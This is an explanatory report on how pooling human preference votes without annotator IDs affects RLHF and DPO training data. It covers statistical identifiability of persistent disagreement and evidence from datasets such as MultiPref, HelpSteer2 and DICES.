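# What is lost when preference data are pooled without annotator identities

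## What does pooling remove from a preference dataset?

A preference dataset is a collection of human judgments about an AI model's answers. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, hire people to read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, or to rate how harmful a piece of text is. This report calls these people annotators, though researchers also call them raters, labelers or workers. Developers use the judgments to train their models and to test whether a finished model is helpful and safe.

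Annotators often disagree. When one dissents from the rest, it is useful to know whether the same person also dissented on the last fifty questions. A dataset can preserve that information with an annotator ID, a code such as "k7" (usually random) that marks all of one person's judgments without naming them. Many datasets contain no such code, and many training methods ignore it where it exists. In both cases the judgments are pooled, which means that each is treated as interchangeable with every other.

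### How a vote becomes a training signal

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its early preference data. An annotator wrote a message to the model (the prompt), saw two answers and chose the more helpful and honest one. The conversation then continued, typically yielding about four such choices. For a second dataset, annotators tried to provoke the model into bad behavior and picked the more harmful answer. Annotators could also indicate how strong their preference was, but Anthropic discarded the choices with the weakest preference and gave the rest equal weight. This removed information about preference strength, separately from any loss of annotator identities.

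What remains of each choice is a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Developers then train a reward model on these triples. A reward model is usually a language model that they have altered to put out a single number, a score *r* for how good an answer is. To connect scores with votes they rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for comparisons between pairs:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

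Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of winning the vote, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the votes in the dataset as probable as possible under this formula, by minimizing the sum of −log P over all the recorded choices. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure as widely used.

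The Bradley–Terry formula includes two answers and, implicitly, a prompt, but it has no term for the annotator. If two people vote in opposite ways on the same pair, the model treats their votes as two flips of one coin, and the difference between the answers' scores determines the coin's bias.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the finished reward model as a stand-in for human judges. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers also add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, because a model that chases the score without restraint can drift into strange text. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability before this training began, then the quantity to maximize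 is the average of

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where β sets the weight of the penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. The trick is algebraic. The model that maximizes the expression above gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving this for *r* gives β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels when one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs nothing but the difference. So developers can put the log-ratios straight into the formula and train the language model on the votes themselves. With w for the chosen answer, l for the rejected one and σ for the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss for one vote is

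−log σ( β · [log(π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)) − log(π(l|x)/π₀(l|x))] )

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari et al., 2026) points out that β is normally one fixed number for the whole dataset, which amounts to assuming that every vote is equally decisive, whoever cast it.

Standard RLHF and DPO use three fields per vote. They would not use a fourth field for annotator IDs, which is probably partly why datasets so often omit it.

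### Five ways to keep the same votes

Suppose that several annotators vote on each comparison. A developer can store or publish their votes in more or less detail. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, distinguished four levels of detail. They had in mind datasets where annotators label a text as, say, hateful or not hateful, but the scheme carries over to preference comparisons. It skips one case that has since become important, in which individual votes are available but nothing shows which of them came from the same person. Adding that case (number 3 below) gives a scale of five steps, from the poorest to the richest:

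1. one majority label per comparison
2. a distribution of votes per comparison, such as 60% for A and 40% for B
3. individual votes without links
4. individual votes with an annotator ID that links them
5. linked votes together with demographic or survey data about each annotator

The following invented example starts with the data before pooling. Five annotators each judged three pairs of answers. In every pair, A is the short answer and B is the long one.

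| ID | Age | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k7 | under 35 | A | A | A |
| m2 | under 35 | A | A | A |
| w3 | under 35 | A | B | A |
| q4 | 35 or over | A | A | B |
| t9 | 35 or over | B | B | B |

If the age column is removed first, nobody can discover that the two older annotators cast four of the five votes for long answers. Two people are too few to support a conclusion about an age group, though two thousand might be enough. Readers can still see that t9 always prefers the long answer and that k7 and m2 never do.

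Removing the IDs and shuffling the votes within each column preserves all fifteen votes, including the five for B, but we can no longer tell which ones t9 cast. The same columns could have come from five annotators who each preferred the long answer exactly once. The remaining votes therefore don't show whether one annotator dissented consistently or every annotator dissented occasionally.

Replacing the votes with percentages (80/20, 60/40 and 60/40) loses almost nothing here, since anyone who knows that five people voted can recover the votes. Averaging loses more when annotators give scores instead of choosing an answer. Suppose they score each answer from 1 to 5. If one annotator gives 5 to A and 1 to B, and another does the reverse, both answers average 3, the same result as if both annotators had given each answer a 3.

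Finally, keeping only the majority labels leaves A, A, A. A clear vote and two close ones now look identical. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, criticize common training methods for this same flaw, since they treat a 3-to-2 vote like a unanimous one. Nothing in the labels shows that t9 took part, though t9 cast a fifth of all the votes.

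Anyone who holds the richer forms of a dataset can compute the poorer ones, but not the reverse. For this reason, Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend publishing individual labels with anonymous links to annotators and letting users of the dataset decide how to aggregate them. They used such links to measure how well each annotator agreed with the majority label, using Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In a dataset of emotion labels, 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3 on "disgust". In a sentiment dataset that also held demographic data, the average was 0.42 among White annotators and 0.37 among Black annotators. They acknowledge that a low score may only mean that an annotator was careless, but without the links nobody could compute the scores.

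The example assumed several votes per comparison, but many preference datasets have only one. In those datasets, the majority label, the distribution and the unlinked vote are the same. No two people judged the same pair, so disagreement can only appear as a pattern across pairs, such as one annotator repeatedly choosing long answers and another choosing short ones. Pooling removes the IDs needed to see that pattern, so it does the most damage in datasets where disagreement is already hardest to see.

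### Where the main datasets stand

The public datasets fall at quite different points on this scale. HH-RLHF contains roughly 160,000 comparisons, which Anthropic published with the work of Bai and colleagues. HelpSteer2, from NVIDIA, and MultiPref each hold more than 10,000 pairs of answers with several votes per pair. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment were recruited widely to capture differences in values and culture; the annotator counts for these two datasets come from Imai and colleagues. In the safety benchmark *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100 instead of choosing between answers.

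| Dataset | Annotators and votes | Annotator information in the release |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 143 people answered a survey of the workforce; one vote per comparison | None for individual votes |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 votes per pair | Individual votes, no IDs |
| MultiPref | 227 annotators; 4 votes per pair | Annotator IDs |
| PRISM | Over 1,500 annotators | Demographic data and value profiles |
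| Community Alignment | 3,196 annotators | Demographic data |
| PluriHarms | 100 annotators; 100 ratings per prompt | Demographic and psychological traits |

DICES, a set of safety ratings that Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, resembles PluriHarms. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites it as a model of careful recruitment because its makers sought out a wide range of annotators so that analysts could compare ratings across demographic groups.

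Unlinked votes are a separate step on the scale because of HelpSteer2. NVIDIA's first release gave only the mean of the annotators' scores, as Xu and colleagues note, and left out the items with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work at NVIDIA, later published the individual annotations, including those for the missing items. Users could then see which pairs had split the annotators and by how much, but they still could not see whether the person who dissented on one pair had also dissented on another.

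Huang and colleagues ran into this gap when they tried to estimate how reliable each annotator was. MultiPref includes annotator IDs, but for HelpSteer2 they had to use each annotation's position in the list instead, treating each of the six positions as if it were one person. Estimated reliability ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 across positions, and they take these systematic differences as evidence that the positions carry useful information. They may be right, because the positions should look alike if the annotations were in random order. But a position can mix the votes of many people, so a difference between two positions doesn't prove that either corresponds to a person. Huang and colleagues themselves say that the substitute does not recover true identities and may add noise.

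An ID is also of little use unless the annotator cast enough votes. MultiPref has four votes on each of its 10,461 pairs, an average of about 184 per annotator, but the number varies widely between annotators. Huang and colleagues traced most of their extremely low reliability estimates to people who had labeled very few items. In PluriHarms, by contrast, all 100 annotators rated all 150 prompts, for a complete grid of 15,000 ratings.

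A few demographic fields do not replace an annotator ID, because two women of the same age and education would look like one annotator. But Li and colleagues collected 10 demographic and 21 psychological measures, and hardly any two people out of 100 will match on all 31. A full profile like this can serve as an ID, which is also why such profiles raise privacy questions.

### Recording, using and publishing an ID

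A developer may have recorded annotator IDs even if its public dataset omits them. Developers decide separately whether to record who cast each vote, whether to use that information in training, and whether to publish it. They have combined these choices in different ways.

Bai and colleagues report that roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of Anthropic's early preference data at one stage, so the company must have recorded who did what. The team used this record to manage its workforce. It reviewed the writing of the most prolific workers, listed people to keep working with, and banned a few whose data were very poor. In training, however, every remaining comparison counted the same. The public files don't identify workers, so outside researchers can't tell which comparisons came from the same person. Anthropic also ran a demographic survey, but the answers were anonymous, so it appears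 that even the company could not have matched comparisons to age or education.

OpenAI's earliest experiments also used annotator identities to manage annotators but not to model them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) sent 5% of their queries to five different labelers to measure agreement, and they threw away the data of low-quality workers. An earlier version of the task asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which the team had to normalize because two good labelers would often use the scale differently, one more generously than the other. Correcting for a generous rater requires knowing which ratings came from that person. A choice between two answers needs no such correction, since generosity raises both scores. The switch to comparisons therefore removed one routine need for IDs, which may help explain why they never entered the training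 step, but it did not address differences in what people want.

OpenAI's TL;DR dataset contains comparisons between summaries of online posts. To collect them, Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, kept only labelers who worked fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers. This screening uses annotator identities before the data are pooled. It removes careless labelers, but it can also remove people who consistently see things differently from OpenAI's staff. A developer can therefore rely heavily on identities and still end up with less disagreement in the data than an unscreened pool would contain.

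Training can also preserve some of the links between an annotator's choices and discard others. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, each labeler ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025). A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, all from one person. OpenAI kept the comparisons from each prompt together as a single unit in training. This preserved the link within a prompt, but nothing in the procedure connected a labeler's choices across prompts.

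### What laboratories disclose

Developers of large commercial models disclose little about their preference data, and they disclose less than they used to. Chalkidis reviewed the published documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. He checked each family's documents for answers to ten questions, including who the annotators were, how many votes they gave and what the developer did with the votes.

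The early reports give some information about annotators. OpenAI disclosed in 2022 that it had hired 40 contractors, of whom just over half were in Southeast Asia, 17% were in the United States, and three quarters were under 35. Anthropic published its survey results the same year. In 2023, Meta reported gathering about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 and described the tests annotation applicants had to pass, but did not give the number of annotators or their demographics. Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but it is unclear whether these included collecting preferences. Chalkidis found no information about the hiring of annotators for Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen.

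Later documents contain less information. OpenAI gave no further details about hiring from GPT-4 onward. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic stated that it works with data work platforms, which engage and manage the workers. It is unclear from the documents for Claude 4 and GPT-5 how human votes entered the training, or whether they did. They may well not have, because developers now have AI models produce much of the feedback that people used to give. Meta acknowledged as early as Llama 3 that most of its training data came from models. Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the decline in disclosure, including this shift, trade secrecy, and the field's turn toward reasoning and other new abilities.

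None of the survey's ten questions is about annotator IDs, so it is not publicly known whether the developers of the recent models surveyed record who cast each vote or use the IDs in training. Of the six model families, only Claude has a public preference dataset, HH-RLHF.

Paying annotators and checking their work both require a record of who did what, so pooled data do not mean that the laboratories threw that record away. But if a platform hires and manages the annotators, the record may stay with the platform. A laboratory that receives only the votes would then be pooling them without having decided to.

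## Can pooled votes show whether a disagreement is persistent?

In the invented example with five annotators, the shuffled votes for long answers could have come mostly from one consistent dissenter, or from five people who each dissented once. A few thousand more pooled votes would not settle the question, because they would only give a more precise estimate of what share of people pick each answer.

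### Two populations behind one 70/30 vote

Suppose many people choose between answers A and B to the same prompt. In a divided population, 75% of people lean toward A and 25% toward B, and each person's vote matches their leaning 90% of the time. The other 10% of votes result from slips, moods and hasty readings. A receives 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the votes. In a uniform population, each person finds the answers close and picks A 70% of the time, so A also receives 70% of the votes.

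A developer would probably want to treat the two populations differently. A quarter of the divided population usually prefers B, and a model that adapts to its user could give it to them. The uniform population has no such group, so the developer can reasonably treat the 30% of votes for B as noise. But a pooled vote amounts to picking a random person and recording one answer, and in both populations that answer is A with probability 0.7.

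Repeat answers from the same person distinguish the two populations. In both, two different people disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. A person from the divided population who judges the pair twice contradicts their first answer 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. For a person from the uniform population, that rate is also 42%.

Statisticians have long known that the spread of pooled yes/no votes does not show whether people differ in how likely they are to vote yes. Bolker (2011), in *reference on unidentifiability of observation-level variance in Bernoulli variables?*, a post to a mailing list for users of the statistics language R, quotes an explanation by Peter Dalgaard. A quantity that can only be 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p), where p is its mean. If every person has a different p, the variance of a single answer from a random person is still p(1 − p), with p now the average. *A combined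 beta and normal random-effects model* adds that yes/no data can show extra spread only if they have some grouping, such as repeated measurements of one person.

### What the votes fix and what they leave open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly how much pooled votes leave undetermined. Count a preference for A as +1 and a preference for B as −1. A person may also have no strict preference, because the answers seem tied or impossible to compare, and that counts as 0. Each person then has a mean answer *m*, the average they would give if they could judge the pair afresh many times, and a probability *a* of having no strict preference on any one occasion. Three numbers describe the population's view of the pair:

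- μ, the average direction of preference, is the mean of *m* across people.
- τ, persistent disagreement, is the variance of *m* across people.
- α, the share with no strict preference, is the mean of *a* across people.

In the divided population, *m* is 0.8 for three quarters of the people and −0.8 for the rest, so μ = 0.4 and τ = 0.48. In the uniform population, *m* is 0.4 for everyone, so μ = 0.4 and τ = 0. Both have α = 0.

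Many annotation tasks force a choice, and Saravanan and colleagues assume that people with no preference then flip a fair coin. Under that assumption A's share of the votes is (1 + μ)/2. Neither τ nor α appears in the expression. The votes therefore fix μ, and the central theorem describes what remains possible for the other two. Every combination that satisfies both of these conditions can occur, and no others can:

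0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ|

0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

For a 70/30 vote, α can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.6, and τ can reach 0.84. Only a unanimous vote forces both to zero. These four populations all produce 70/30:

| Population | α | τ | Chance that a person contradicts their own first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: everyone picks A 70% of the time | 0 | 0 | 42% |
| Divided: 75% lean to A, 25% to B, each 90% consistent | 0 | 0.48 | 18% |
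| Fixed camps: 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B | 0 | 0.84 | 0% |
| Indifferent majority: 40% always pick A, 60% have no preference | 0.6 | 0.24 | 30% |

In the last population, τ is well above zero even though nobody prefers B, because people who always want A differ persistently from people who don't care. A positive τ shows that people differ in a stable way, but not that any of them prefer the losing answer.

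Both bounds come from a constraint on each individual. Someone who has no preference with probability *a* leans one way or the other with probability 1 − *a*, so |m| ≤ 1 − *a*. Averaging over people gives the first condition, |μ| ≤ 1 − α. Since m lies between −1 and 1, m² ≤ |m|, so the average of m² is also at most 1 − α. That average equals μ² + τ (a variance is the mean square minus the squared mean), which gives the second condition, μ² + τ ≤ 1 − α.

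The other half shows that every combination inside the bounds can occur, by constructing a population for it. If people are identical, all with mean answer μ and chance α of no preference, then τ = 0. τ reaches its maximum, 1 − α − μ², in a population of fixed types, where a share (1 − α + μ)/2 always prefers A, a share (1 − α − μ)/2 always prefers B, and a share α never has a preference. Mixing these two populations leaves μ and α unchanged and makes τ proportional to the share of people drawn from the fixed-type population, so τ can take every value in between.

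No analysis of pooled votes can reliably show whether a disagreement is persistent. Suppose an algorithm labels the pooled votes either "persistent" or "wavering". The votes follow the same distribution in the divided and the uniform population, so the algorithm outputs "persistent" with the same probability *x* in both. It is wrong with probability *x* in the uniform population and 1 − *x* in the divided one, and at least one of those is 50% or more. Saravanan and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of votes, and for votes on many questions at once, if each vote is an independent draw.

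The argument does not use the Bradley–Terry model, so a better model of the votes would not help. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion. It shows that a set of comparisons encodes the probability of preferring one answer to another in each context, regardless of how the votes came about. That probability is (1 + μ)/2 in this section's notation.

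The fair-coin assumption is optimistic, because people with no preference may well click on the longer answer or on whichever comes first. Pooled votes then do not determine even μ. Suppose 10% of people prefer A, 30% prefer B, and the remaining 60% don't care but always pick the longer answer, which happens to be A. A wins 70% of the votes, although the people with a preference favor B by three to one. In Saravanan and colleagues' general formula, the votes determine only μ + cα, where *c* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how biased the choices of people with no preference are. Letting annotators abstain would measure α directly, though that design has its own drawbacks.

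### Asking the same person twice

Repeated answers supply the missing information about τ through a short calculation. With votes coded as +1 and −1, the product of two votes is 1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree, so the chance of disagreement is (1 − average product)/2. For two different people the votes are independent, and the average product is μ². For two answers from one person with mean answer *m*, the average product is m², and across the population that averages to μ² + τ. Hence:

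disagreement between two different people = (1 − μ²)/2

disagreement between two answers from one person = (1 − μ² − τ)/2

Subtracting the second from the first leaves a gap of τ/2. The gap is 42% − 18% = 24 percentage points in the divided population, where τ is 0.48, and 12 points in the indifferent majority, where τ is 0.24. The uniform population has no gap.

Two answers per person are enough to measure how much people differ, but far too few to show what kinds of people there are. Suppose four sevenths of people have fixed views, split 70/30 between A and B, while everyone else answers at random, picking A 70% of the time. This mixed population also has μ = 0.4 and τ = 0.48, so neither two nor three answers per person can distinguish it from the divided population, where everyone leans one way but occasionally picks the other option. A fourth answer would separate them only slightly,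 since 65.6% of the divided population would give the same answer all four times, compared with 67.8% of the mixed one.

Saravanan and colleagues also simulated how missing links hurt a developer who has to choose a response to disagreement. The developer could average it away as noise ("denoise"), serve different people differently ("personalize"), or collect more information before deciding ("query"). They generated 360 questions, 120 for each response. The "personalize" questions had τ = 0.35, the "query" questions had α = 0.35, and all other values of τ and α were 0.02. All three sets used the same values of μ, so pooled votes could not distinguish the sets even in principle.

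The votes-only baseline was fixed to always answer "denoise", so it was right on exactly a third of the questions. With repeated answers alone, the decision rule identified the "personalize" questions but misclassified the "query" questions as noise. With abstentions alone, it identified the "query" questions but missed the "personalize" ones. It identified all three classes reliably only when it had both kinds of data. The simulation used no human votes and trained no model, so it illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how often real disagreements fall into each class.

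### Links across different questions

An annotator ID mostly links one person's answers to different questions, and only occasionally two answers to the same question, but both kinds of link are informative. Suppose there are three groups of 100 people, and each person answers two questions. In the first group, one bloc votes A on both questions and an opposing bloc votes B on both. In the second, everyone flips a coin for each answer. In the third, four equal factions have firm views on both questions, but a person's view on one is unrelated to their view on the other.

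| Answers to questions 1 and 2 | Two blocs | Coin-flippers | Four factions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| A and B | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| B and A | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| B and B | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Total votes for A on question 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total votes for A on question 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The totals are identical in all three columns. The linked pairs show the two blocs, since nobody switches blocs between questions, but they don't distinguish the four factions from the coin-flippers, whose pairs look the same on average. To tell those two apart, someone would have to repeat a question, because faction members would give the same answer again and coin-flippers would contradict themselves half the time. Linking answers across questions can therefore miss disagreement that is persistent but follows no common pattern.

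Where a pattern does exist, these links can establish persistence without repeated questions. Suppose the people in the divided population lean the same way on a second question, again with 90% consistency. Then 61% of them vote A twice, 21% vote B twice, and 18% split their votes. The figures for the uniform population are 49%, 9% and 42%. If a person's answers are independent apart from their stable leanings, the covariance between the two votes equals the covariance between people's mean answers to the two questions. In the divided population, this covariance is 0.48. Its square cannot exceed the product of the variances of people's mean answers to the two questions. The variance for the second question is at most 0.84, so τ on the first question must be at least 0.48²/0.84, or about 0.27. The true value is 0.48, but a value of 0.27 is enough to rule out the uniform population.

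Subgroups are patterns of this kind. To find one, an analyst looks for people who answer alike across many questions. With ten questions, a coin-flipper votes the same way on all of them about once in 500 tries, while a member of a firm bloc does so every time. Vote shares for each question cannot replace the links between one person's answers. If 30% of people dissent on one question and 30% on the next, the two minorities may be the same people or have no member in common.

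Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from choices. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) cites a 1998 result by Fishburn that different distributions of preferences can produce identical choice frequencies. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) finds that, in a model of choices between gambles with three possible prizes, an analyst can determine the distribution by knowing how the same people choose across three pairs of gambles, provided the preferences they might have can be suitably restricted. Linking each person's choices in this way closely resembles keeping annotator IDs.

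Few preference datasets let researchers compare both different people's judgments of the same item and one person's judgments across items. *Whose Gold?* (2026) looked for datasets in which several identifiable annotators had judged the same item, and describes them as scarce. PRISM records who gave each rating, but it assigns only one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. MultiPref allows both comparisons, with two crowdworkers and two screened experts judging each pair.

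### Assumptions in place of links

Pooled votes can sometimes reveal subgroups if the analyst assumes enough about how people choose. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied a population with exactly two types of people, each following its own Bradley–Terry model over the same set of items. They proved that with at least five items, the pooled vote shares for all pairs almost always determine both sets of scores and the size of each group.

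Counting equations and unknowns partly explains why the threshold is five items. Five items form ten pairs, which give ten observed shares. There are nine unknowns, made up of four relative scores for each group and the proportion of people in the first group. Four items give only six shares for seven unknowns. Having enough equations does not guarantee a single solution, and the proof needed algebraic geometry to show that the solution is unique. The "almost" refers to what the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) calls generic identifiability, which allows exceptions that make up only a vanishing fraction of the possible parameter values.

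This does not contradict Saravanan and colleagues, because the extra information comes from assuming that each individual obeys the Bradley–Terry formula. Without that assumption, the same ten shares could have come from a uniform population in which every individual's chance of choosing each item equals the pooled share. If real people depart from the formula, the two-group analysis may report two groups where there is one. The analysis also needs votes on all ten pairings of the same five items, whereas a typical preference dataset has one pair of answers per prompt. An analyst could assume that some feature, such as length, matters in the same way across prompts, but it may not be possible to check that assumption from the votes either.

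*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) reports an experiment with two simulated coffee drinkers. One likes iced coffee and the other likes it hot, and the dataset records their choices between temperatures but not who made them. A reward model built for a single annotator captured neither taste. A model that allowed for two annotators separated them without IDs, but the same approach failed in a larger experiment, which suggests that it is fragile.

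*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) finds that, in its setting, two-way choices cannot identify hidden differences between annotators, but rankings of three answers can. Each ranking contains three comparisons from one person, so those three comparisons are linked even if the dataset has no annotator IDs. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* reports that training toward the average reward also requires additional information about annotators.

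### How far repeated answers can be trusted

The τ/2 rule assumes that a person's second answer is independent of their first, apart from the influence of their stable tendencies. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will look more consistent than they are. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023) describe this as a general problem with repeated survey questions that leads researchers to overestimate the reliability of answers. In a preference dataset, it would inflate τ.

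The effect can be sizeable. When Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, questioned people again after about 20 minutes, 60% could reproduce their earlier answer, an estimated 17% because of memory. Neither longer intervals within the same survey nor a task designed to interfere with memory reduced the effect. As an illustration, if annotators copied their first vote from memory 17% of the time and otherwise judged afresh, self-contradiction in the uniform population would fall from 42% to about 35%. The rule would then give τ = 0.14 even though nobody differs from anybody else, just below the 0.15 threshold above which the simulated developer would personalize. Long AI answers may be harder to remember than survey questions, but these results suggest that a short break can't be relied on to prevent memory effects.

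Waiting days before a retest should make people less likely to remember their earlier answers, but it also gives them time to change their minds. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest of ten people who compared AI answers again after three days. They favored the same answer in 73.9% of the cases where they had first called one "much better", and in 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better". Ten people are too few for a firm estimate, and some of the changes may have been moves to "about the same" instead of reversals. Still, these people were evidently not just repeating their earlier choices from memory. A single retest can't show whether they wavered at random or had changed their minds. If they had changed their minds, τ would miss disagreement that was real on both days.

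Political scientists have argued for decades over what such instability means. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability?* describes the two positions: many respondents have no real opinion, or flawed questions obscure stable opinions. Hill and Kriesi (2001) tested Philip Converse's influential model, which divided people into those with stable opinions and those whose answers were unstable, and found that the unstable group was not simply answering at random. Annotators show similar instability. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that the same person often gives conflicting scores to similar prompts.

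A confusing question can therefore hide a deep division. Suppose the same divided population gets instructions so badly worded that people vote with their leaning only 60% of the time instead of 90%. Nobody's leaning has changed, but τ drops from 0.48 to 0.03. A low τ means that people's answers to this question, under these instructions, do not differ much in a stable way, though people may still want different things.

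A high τ doesn't prove a difference in values either. Saravanan and colleagues point out that stable differences can come from different interpretations of the task or different grading standards. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "detailed" will vote for long answers as reliably as one who prefers them on reflection.

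## How much of the disagreement in real data is persistent?

Measuring persistent disagreement requires annotators who each judged many items, and IDs that link each annotator's votes. Most datasets with both contain safety ratings. For ordinary comparisons between two answers, the evidence mainly covers how often annotators disagree and what they seem to disagree about.

### How often annotators disagree

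Zhang and colleagues counted disagreements in MultiPref, where four people compared each pair of answers, and in HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators picked different winners and at least one had more than a slight preference. About 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. These include the 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs where one annotator clearly preferred the first answer and another clearly preferred the second.

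To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. Three of them then labeled the same 50 new pairs from each dataset to test whether they applied the categories consistently, and they agreed moderately well (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6 for both datasets). A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

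| Likely cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
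| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |

The zeros for HelpSteer2 are probably due to its prompts. MultiPref includes some prompts from a collection that Anthropic built to test harmlessness, and these produce more refusals for annotators to disagree about.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. Xu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that pure error accounts for fewer than a quarter of the cases. These conclusions go further than the method allows. Suppose all annotators agree on which answer is better, but each clicks on the other one 10% of the time. With four votes per pair, 1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴ = 34% of the pairs would still be split, and with three votes, 27% would be. These numbers are not far from the observed 39% and 24%, although nobody in the example has a minority taste. The comparison is rough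 because the real counts also involved ties and strengths of preference, but disagreement rates of this size are clearly possible without any persistent disagreement. The rate also rises with the number of people who vote on each pair, which makes rates from different datasets hard to compare.

The causes in the table make stable tastes more plausible but don't establish them. In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers have 356 and 53 words. Length may have split the annotators, but we can't tell from the text whether the person who chose the 53-word answer always wants short answers or was just tired of reading at the time.

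Linking votes to annotators could settle how much of the disagreement is persistent. Zhang and colleagues report that 189 people annotated an average of 225 MultiPref examples each, and roughly 1,000 people annotated about 75 HelpSteer2 examples each. Even 75 votes would be enough to detect a strong preference, since someone who chose the shorter answer 70% of the time would be about three and a half standard errors from an even split. Anyone can run this check on MultiPref using the published IDs, but running it on HelpSteer2 would require access to NVIDIA's or its contractor's records.

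### How much comes from the person

The early evidence that disagreement follows individuals comes from labels other than preferences. Prabhakaran and colleagues (2021) measured how well each annotator agreed with the majority label. On "disgust", 27 annotators rarely matched the majority, and in the sentiment dataset more than 450 of 1,481 annotators, nearly a third, had very low agreement with it. For "joy", the majority label fit most annotators about equally well.

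Some of this spread is due to chance. The sentiment annotators labeled an average of about 40 texts each, so few that a kappa score can easily be off by 0.15. Within each racial group that the researchers compared in detail, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.26, so sampling error might explain a third of the variance. The rest reflects differences between people, including how carefully they labeled as well as their perspectives.

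The DICES safety ratings allow a more direct estimate. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two collections of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In the smaller collection, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations on 16 safety questions. The team removed 19 raters whose work looked careless, leaving 104. In the larger collection, 173 raters in the United States and India (160 after similar screening) judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 raters per conversation. If a rater answered "yes" to any safety question, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater.

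Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analyzed both collections together, with 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and about 101,000 verdicts of safe, unsure or unsafe. They used multilevel models, which estimate separate effects for raters and conversations. The simplest version treats each verdict as a sum of three parts:

tendency to say "unsafe" = harmfulness of the conversation + strictness of the rater + noise

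A rater's strictness is the same for every conversation, so the model can estimate it only from data that show which verdicts came from the same person. The published table gives the standard deviations in exponentiated form. On the model's own scale, they are 0.89 for conversations and 0.85 for raters, with the noise fixed at 1. Squaring them gives the variances, and about 32% of the total comes from conversations, 28% from raters and 40% from noise. The first two shares add up to 60%, close to the 59% that Homan and colleagues report as explained. Who the rater was therefore mattered almost as much as what the conversation contained.

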